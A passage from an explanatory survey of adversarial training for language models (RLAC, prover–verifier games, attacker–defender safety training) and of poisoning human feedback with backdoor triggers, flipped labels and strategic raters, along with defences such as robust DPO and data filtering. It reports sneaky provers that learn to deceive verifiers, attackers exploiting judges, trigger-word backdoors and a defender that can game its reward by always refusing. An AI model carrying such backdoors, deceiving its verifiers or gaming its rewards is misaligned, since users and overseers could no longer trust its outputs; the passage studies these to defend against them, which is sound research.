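*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets this information from an external validator. The method is meant for training models on long responses, which can go wrong in many places. An eight-sentence biography might contain 30 facts, and checking all of them for every response takes many validator calls. But a biography is free of errors only if its most doubtful fact is correct, so a critic that can find that fact makes the other checks unnecessary.

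In RLAC, the policy writes a biography, and the critic picks a fact that is likely to be wrong. The validator then checks whether the fact appears in the biography and whether Wikipedia supports it. The rewards are:

| The critic's claim | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies a real error | 1 | 0 |
| Picks a correct fact | 0 | 1 |
| Picks something that is not in the biography | 0 | 1 |

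The validator prevents the critic from winning by objecting to every biography. A false objection earns nothing, so the critic can raise its reward only by finding more real errors. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the policy's share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9%.

With a reliable validator, RLAC did slightly better than checking every fact and needed far fewer checks. These are the results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B:

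| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Every fact checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 439,000 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 77,000 |

The policy can still raise its reward by saying less, since a biography with fewer facts gives the critic fewer chances to find an error. This happened with the smaller Qwen3-4B when Wu and colleagues froze the critic. The policy's biographies averaged 17.8 correct facts and 3.8 wrong ones, compared with 21.6 and 4.8 when the critic kept learning. The share of correct facts was slightly higher with the frozen critic, 82.5% against 81.7%, but the biographies had fewer correct facts than the untrained model's, which averaged 19.6.

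For programming, the critic proposes a test that the program might fail. RLAC raised one 7-billion-parameter model's average score on several benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2, while ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tests raised it to 52.3. RLAC's advantage was small, but it ran 192,000 tests during training instead of 7.9 million. When the critic was frozen, the share of its tests that exposed a real error fell from 42% to 34% as the policy adapted, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

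### Provers and verifiers

In a prover–verifier game, the outside information is a set of known answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the game to make solutions to school mathematics problems easier to check. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually unintelligible, and people who had 45 seconds to judge each one became slower and less accurate.

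The game has three roles. A helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that convince a verifier, a sneaky prover tries to write wrong solutions that convince it, and the verifier, a much smaller model, learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. If v is the amount by which a solution's score exceeds the average for that problem and role, the provers' rewards are:

| Prover | Correct, above-average score | Wrong, above-average score | Average score or below |
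|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +v | −v | −1 |
| Sneaky | −v | +v | −1 |

The helpful prover loses reward when it fools the verifier, so it has no incentive to write persuasive errors. This protection works only if the correct answer to every training problem is known.

The game can still fail if the provers write in different styles, because the verifier can then identify the sneaky prover without checking any mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this is why the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool under another version of the reward, which put more weight on correctness.

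With the rewards in the table, the verifier became harder to fool over several rounds. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more reliably. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler and harder for people to find, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Both provers were the same model with different prompts, so a single model learned both to explain itself clearly and to deceive.

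The results depended on the verifier's size. Training worked when the verifier's initial training had used about 1/1,000 to 1/60 as much computing power as the prover's. At 1/10,000, training was unstable and the prover ended up weak. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust and the solutions were hard to read. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though poor settings might also explain the failures.

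Known answers seem to have mattered for training the prover as well as the verifier. In another version, Kirchner and colleagues removed the two roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, which still learned from labelled solutions. The verifier became somewhat more robust, but people in a pilot study did not judge the solutions significantly better.

The main game reduced accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60% of problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only on correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss by first training a solver for accuracy, then a translator that rewrites its solutions in a form the verifier can check. Accuracy on test problems was 57.0% for the solver and 56.9% after translation, compared with 22.3% for a single prover trained to do both jobs. The single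 prover may have done worse partly because it could not reason before writing its proof.

Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translated solutions easier to check. The translator only has to keep the solver's final answer, so its proof is enough to check that answer but may not show how the solver reached it.

Others have tried to get the benefits of a sneaky player without training one. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), one model searches for evidence and another answers from it, with noisy versions of the evidence taking the place of a sneaky searcher. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 was prompted to defend wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions. The verifier, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 6.1% of these answers, or 9.1% when Sonnet was also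 told that the verifier was a smaller model. A prover trained on the verifier's verdicts might well fool it more often than Sonnet did with fixed instructions.

### Attackers and defenders

In safety training, the attacker writes prompts meant to draw out harmful responses, and the defender learns not to give them. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), an attacker that trained alone ended up using a few similar themes, even when it started from very different requests. When one model learned both roles, its attacks stayed diverse, probably because the defender kept learning to resist the familiar ones.

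The attacker can also exploit the judge that rewards it. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker to rewrite harmful requests. A judge model scored the target model's response 0 if it was safe, 0.5 if it was controversial and 1 if it was unsafe, and the attacker received this score as its reward. The score didn't depend on whether the response was relevant to the original request, so the attacker could earn high rewards with prompts that had drifted from that request. Such prompts were poor tests of whether the target would comply with the original request.

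Zhang and colleagues now reward the attacker only if its prompt stays similar enough to the original request. This closes the most obvious loophole, but the check compares only the two prompts, so a response that drifts from the request could still earn a reward.

The judge that supplied the reward rated 92.8% of the trained attacker's attempts as successful, while GPT-4.1 rated 86.3% as successful. This gap may reflect the first judge's lower threshold for rating a response unsafe, rather than the attacker having learned to exploit that judge, because the two judges disagreed even more about some attacks from methods that had not trained against either of them.

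The defender in this system, a small model that writes an instruction to place before the user's prompt, can also exploit its reward. If it trains only on harmful requests, it can earn the full reward by producing the same refusal every time. Zhang and colleagues therefore mixed in harmless mathematics problems, where a correct solution earns 0.8, plus up to 0.2 for being short. If half of the prompts are harmless, a defender that always causes a refusal averages 0.5, while one that prevents every harmful response and allows correct solutions of half the maximum length averages 0.95.

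Both players improved over four rounds. Zhang and colleagues measured this against fixed opponents, which matters because a steady success rate between two players that learn together could mean both are improving or neither is. Across several types of attack and target models, the defender reduced the average attack success rate to 11.6%, compared with 19.9% for the best competing defence. Accuracy on general reasoning tests barely changed.

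Those reasoning tests are weak evidence that the defender is not over-cautious. They consisted of school mathematics problems and exam questions on many subjects, few of which resemble an attack. The harmless training problems also came from school mathematics. An over-cautious defender is more likely to fail on a harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as a parent asking how much paracetamol would harm a child.

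## What happens when the people giving feedback want to corrupt the model?

Developers control the opponents they build into training, but they can't choose the aims of the people who label their data. Some bad labels are random errors by careful raters. Others come from strategic raters, who exaggerate their real preferences to pull the model further their way, or from attackers, who label falsely to plant a behaviour that the developers would reject. Random errors mostly weaken what a model learns, whereas an attack can reverse what it learns about one subject and leave the rest intact.

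### What flipped labels do to a score

Suppose people prefer response A to response B 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's score is then higher by log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. If random errors reverse a share ε of the labels, the observed preference for A is

0.9(1 − ε) + 0.1ε

| Labels flipped | Observed preference for A | Inferred score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
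| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 42% | −0.32 |
| 100% | 10% | −2.20 |

Randomly flipping fewer than half of the preference labels shrinks the gap between two responses' scores but doesn't change which one scores higher. Collecting more labels of the same quality doesn't restore the gap. If 90% of the labels would favor one response without flips, and 20% are flipped at random, the observed preference converges on 74%.

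An attacker can choose which labels to flip, so the overall share of flipped labels is a misleading measure of the damage. In a dataset of 50,000 pairs, 200 flipped labels are 0.4% of the total. If they were spread at random, they would reduce the gap only from 2.20 to 2.16. But if the dataset contains 200 comparisons about a particular medicine and the attacker flips them all, the gap on that subject becomes −2.20.

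Attackers can also use a backdoor attack, in which they add a trigger, such as an unusual word, to the prompts they poison. The model learns to misbehave only when the trigger appears. Honest raters don't use the trigger, so every label on prompts containing it comes from the attacker.

### Backdoors through a reward model

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a rater who wants a model to comply with any harmful request that includes a secret word. They used about 42,500 comparisons from HH-RLHF in which people had chosen the less harmful response. In some of these, they added the word to the prompt and reversed the label. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model then scored the safer response higher:

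| Poisoned share | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the training data, made the reward model favour the more harmful response in most pairs that contained a trigger. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

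The policy was harder to corrupt. After PPO, the backdoor worked only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the data, or 3% if the attack covered a single topic or PPO ran for two epochs instead of one. A 13-billion-parameter policy was no more resistant than a 7-billion-parameter one.

One likely reason is that the policy has to write a harmful response before the reward model can reinforce it. Suppose it does so for one in every 1,000 prompts with the trigger. If it answers 212 such prompts once each, it has only a 19% chance of writing even one harmful response.

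The attack also relied on PPO reusing the prompts from the comparisons, with the trigger still in them, and on nobody checking the labels. Running PPO on fresh prompts might have prevented the policy from learning the backdoor.

### Is DPO easier to poison?

With DPO, the harmful response is already in the flipped pair, and the loss directly raises its probability relative to the safe one, so the policy doesn't have to generate it. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. As training on the honest pairs makes the policy favour safe responses, the weight on a flipped pair tends to rise until the policy learns to respond differently when the trigger is present.

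*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO on the same dataset with three 7-billion-parameter models. It reports that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough, compared with at least 4% for PPO. But in the 0.5% case, the attacker picked the most influential pairs, using a copy of the model already trained on clean data. With randomly chosen pairs, both DPO and PPO needed 4% to 5%. Rando and Tramèr had tried a different way of selecting pairs for PPO, which helped little, but a method designed for PPO might work better.

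The length of training mattered too. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of responses from the poisoned Llama 2 model on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Poisoned share | Random pairs, 2 epochs | Selected pairs, 2 epochs | Random pairs, 5 epochs | Selected pairs, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |

After two epochs, selecting the pairs made almost no difference at 0.5%. Most of Rando and Tramèr's PPO runs lasted one epoch, so the comparison between the two methods also reflects different amounts of training.

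An outside attacker would find it hard to select the right pairs, because the most influential ones differ between models. Those for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma, though Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of theirs. Attacks without a trigger were much less practical, since they needed to poison 25% of the data even with selected pairs, and 50% with random ones. A smaller β made DPO more vulnerable, since it let the policy move further from the reference model.

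*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that DPO is more exposed than PPO, because it poisoned randomly chosen pairs for both methods. On the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, poisoning 2% of DPO's pairs made the attack succeed on every test prompt that contained the trigger, while poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had no meaningful effect after PPO.

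They also poisoned the SFT stage, where the model learns to refuse harmful requests. Clean DPO or PPO afterwards appeared to remove the backdoor, but the SFT poisoning still made later attacks easier. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 22) and 1% of DPO's pairs gave an attack success rate near 100%. PPO became vulnerable only when the attacker poisoned both the SFT examples and the reward model's data. SFT poisoning may have made the policy write some harmful responses when it saw the trigger, which PPO could then reinforce. A developer who tested each stage with the others clean would therefore underestimate the danger.

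Sanderson and colleagues consider GRPO robust to label-flipping attacks in their setting. If a verifier supplies the reward, there are no preference labels to flip. But if the reward comes from a reward model trained on poisoned comparisons, GRPO could still learn from the corrupted scores.

### How much the results vary

The amount of poisoned data an attack needs varies between models. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested the same attacks on 22 models trained with DPO. One attack added a trigger to the prompt and a mention of a brand or political topic to the chosen response in 3% of pairs. After training, the trigger raised the rate of such mentions on average by less than 1 percentage point for Yi-1.5-9B, 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B.

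Larger models weren't consistently safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the increase rose from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion. The trigger mattered as much as the model. With the same amount of poison, the increase for Llama-3-8B ranged from 5 to 97 points depending on the trigger.

Fu and colleagues found that the logarithm of the mention rate rises roughly in a straight line with the poisoned share, and concluded that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. Some of their own fitted lines suggest otherwise. For Llama-3-8B and one brand, the line is

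log(mention rate) = 143.4 × poisoned share − 7.41

This gives a rate of 0.06% with no poison, 0.25% when 1% of the data is poisoned, and 4.5% when 3% is poisoned. Small amounts of poison have little effect in this case, but the effect grows faster as the share increases.

Some backdoors also responded to triggers that were not in the training data, so a search of that data would not have found them. In one test, the poisoned prompts gave the current year as 2024 or 2025, and the clean ones gave 2022 or 2023. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was 63 when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and 28 when it gave 2026, which did not appear in training.

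A model can also learn a poisoned preference without fully acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used DPO to train models on data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned to make the models express a negative view of AI. The preference carried over only partly to what the models wrote for new prompts. Measuring how models rank ready-made responses can therefore overstate the effect on their behaviour.

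### False facts from user votes

Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down have less control than paid raters who poison a dataset, because the model writes every response. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether these users can still plant false information. Their simulated attacker could only write prompts and vote on the answers. They trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 examples, 200 of them from the attacker, using KTO, a method that learns from responses individually labeled good or bad.

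The rate at which the model picked the false answer to multiple-choice questions about an invented animal rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so an ordinary benchmark would probably not reveal the attack.

The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The ordinary feedback came from a general dataset, so it probably contained little that contradicted the planted claims. In a real product, honest users might vote on the same subject, which would make the attack harder.

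The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. In runs with up to 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned, it went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. For these facts, most of the evidence is that the model became more willing to choose a false option when offered one, although Hillel and colleagues describe their results as durable changes to the model's knowledge.

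Insecure code was a more serious problem. The model wrote it in 60% of open-ended programming tasks after training on only 200 poisoned examples. The researchers suggest that it is easier to strengthen a tendency the model already has than to teach it a claim that contradicts its earlier training.

They also repeated the invented-animal attack with DPO and called the results comparable, but the effects were only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. DPO was apparently less vulnerable than KTO in this test, so how the training method affects vulnerability depends on the attack.

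### Correcting the loss for random flips

If the flip rate is known, the DPO loss can correct for it. Let L be the ordinary loss on a pair as labelled, and L_rev the loss with the label reversed. Conservative DPO (cDPO) averages the two:

L_cDPO = (1 − ε)L + εL_rev

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed a version called robust DPO (rDPO), which subtracts the reversed loss instead:

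L_rDPO = ((1 − ε)L − εL_rev) / (1 − 2ε)

rDPO assumes that every label has the same independent chance ε of being wrong, that ε is below one half, and that the developer knows ε. Under these assumptions, the average rDPO loss on noisy labels equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean ones.

In the earlier example with 20% flips, ordinary DPO learns a gap of 1.05 instead of 2.20, and cDPO reduces it further, to 0.59. rDPO recovers the full 2.20, but its correction makes training noisier, so it needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO needs with clean data. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% flips and 25 times at 40%.

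Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The average score was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO, compared with 0.99 for DPO on clean labels.

Targeted flips break rDPO's assumption that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Suppose an attacker flips all 200 labels about the medicine, and the developer correctly sets ε to the overall flip rate of 0.4%. DPO then learns a gap of −2.20 on that subject and rDPO learns −2.23, so the correction slightly strengthens the false preference. In Fu and colleagues' tests of poisoned data, an attack lowered the targeted quality by 30.0 points with DPO and 28.6 with rDPO. The drop was smallest with IPO, at 22.7 points, but IPO's responses also changed more when the trigger was absent.

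Average accuracy can hide this weakness, because an attack on a single rare subject would barely change it. *TPO* (2026) proposes another robust version of DPO and measures its resistance to poisoning by average accuracy on preference pairs, with 10% to 40% of the training labels flipped.

### Removing suspicious data

Filters that flag unusual examples have worked for image classifiers, but the three kinds that Pathmanathan and colleagues tried on language models missed most of the poisoned pairs. Those filters were based on internal representations, gradients and high losses. Removing the 10% of pairs with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poisoned pairs when the attacker had selected influential ones, but it missed most of them when the attacker had chosen pairs at random.

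In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) calculate how much flipping each label would change training, then remove the K pairs with the largest possible effect. They don't have to identify the false labels. In their simplified model, the effect is proportional to the distance between the two responses' feature vectors. It is the same whichever response the label favours, so an attacker can't keep a pair from being removed by flipping its label. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

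They proved a limit on how far any attack with up to K flips can move the learned policy from the one that clean data would produce. The proof covers policies that put adjustable weights on fixed features, and the developer needs an upper bound on the number of flips. The limit is looser when the data covers some kinds of response poorly, which is where a few flips can do the most damage. If there was no attack, the method discards K useful pairs, the ones with the most dissimilar responses. Pairs of this kind caused little likelihood displacement in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

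Developers can also filter feedback by user. *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses a known difference in quality between models to judge which users' feedback to trust. This can expose careless users, but it would probably miss an attacker who labels honestly on every subject except one.

Filtering out annotators can also change whose values the model learns. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that, in two preference datasets, inconsistent annotators' errors leaned in a particular direction instead of canceling out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A determined attacker can also pass this filter by labeling consistently.

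### Raters who exaggerate

A strategic rater can gain influence by exaggerating a real preference. Suppose two raters each supply half of the labels. On repeated comparisons, one chooses A over B 70% of the time and the other chooses A 20% of the time. The pooled preference for A is 45%, so B scores higher. If the first rater starts choosing A every time, the pooled preference rises to 60% and A scores higher.

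*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that in its model of pooled RLHF, raters always gain by overstating how strongly they feel, and gain more the more they overstate it.

Limiting each rater's share of the labels reduces this influence. If the first rater were one of 100, the same exaggeration would raise the pooled preference by only 0.3 percentage points. But the limit has to apply to each subject separately, since a rater with 0.4% of all labels might supply every label on one subject. Attackers can also get around the limit by opening more accounts.

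A strategyproof method goes further and makes honesty every rater's best choice. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show why existing methods fall short of this. In everyday terms, one of their examples has a rater who values only accuracy and another who values only friendliness:

| Response | Accuracy | Friendliness | Total |
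|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, a method that maximises their total satisfaction chooses A. But if the first rater pretends to dislike friendliness as much as the second likes it, their stated preferences about friendliness cancel out and the method chooses B. The first rater's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls to zero.

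Preventing this can greatly reduce accuracy. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k raters and no further assumptions, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. With ten raters, that is 10%. The result follows from a theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either always obey one particular rater or always choose between the same two options.

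The Pessimistic Median of MLEs method gives up perfect strategyproofness. It estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature of a response, then takes the median weight across raters. If five raters give a feature weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the median is 3. If the last rater claimed a weight of 1,000 instead, the average would rise from 4 to 202, but the median would still be 3. The method also allows for errors in the estimates by choosing the policy with the best worst-case result across the plausible medians.

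With d features and n comparisons from each rater, a rater's possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), provided those comparisons cover the possible policies well. The policy's shortfall from the best average satisfaction has two parts, which grow roughly in proportion to

√(d/k) and k√(d/n)

More raters reduce the first part but increase the second. If the number of raters doubles, each rater has to label four times as many comparisons to keep the second part constant, so the project needs eight times as many comparisons in total.

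A median also doesn't account for how strongly people feel. If two raters give a feature a weight of −0.1 and a third gives it +1, the average is positive but the median is −0.1, so the method discourages the feature even though the third rater strongly prefers it. The guarantee depends on the median approaching the average as more raters join, which may not happen if a minority feels much more strongly than everyone else. It also assumes that the policy can adjust every feature independently, but some features are linked. For example, a more thorough answer is usually longer.

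*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) takes another approach, which aims to give truthful workers more long-term influence or pay than they could get by misreporting. This should deter people who want money or lasting influence from misreporting, but an attacker who only wants to plant one behaviour may be willing to lose both.

Even when every rater is honest, whoever assigns the work can influence the result. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) used people's past judgements to decide who would evaluate which items. In experiments on chatbot safety and hazards in videos, this changed the learned scores and decisions, although each person did the same amount of work and each item received the same number of judgements. As safeguards, they tested restricting the mix of items each person evaluates and adjusting the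 model's scores with a separate set of reference judgements.
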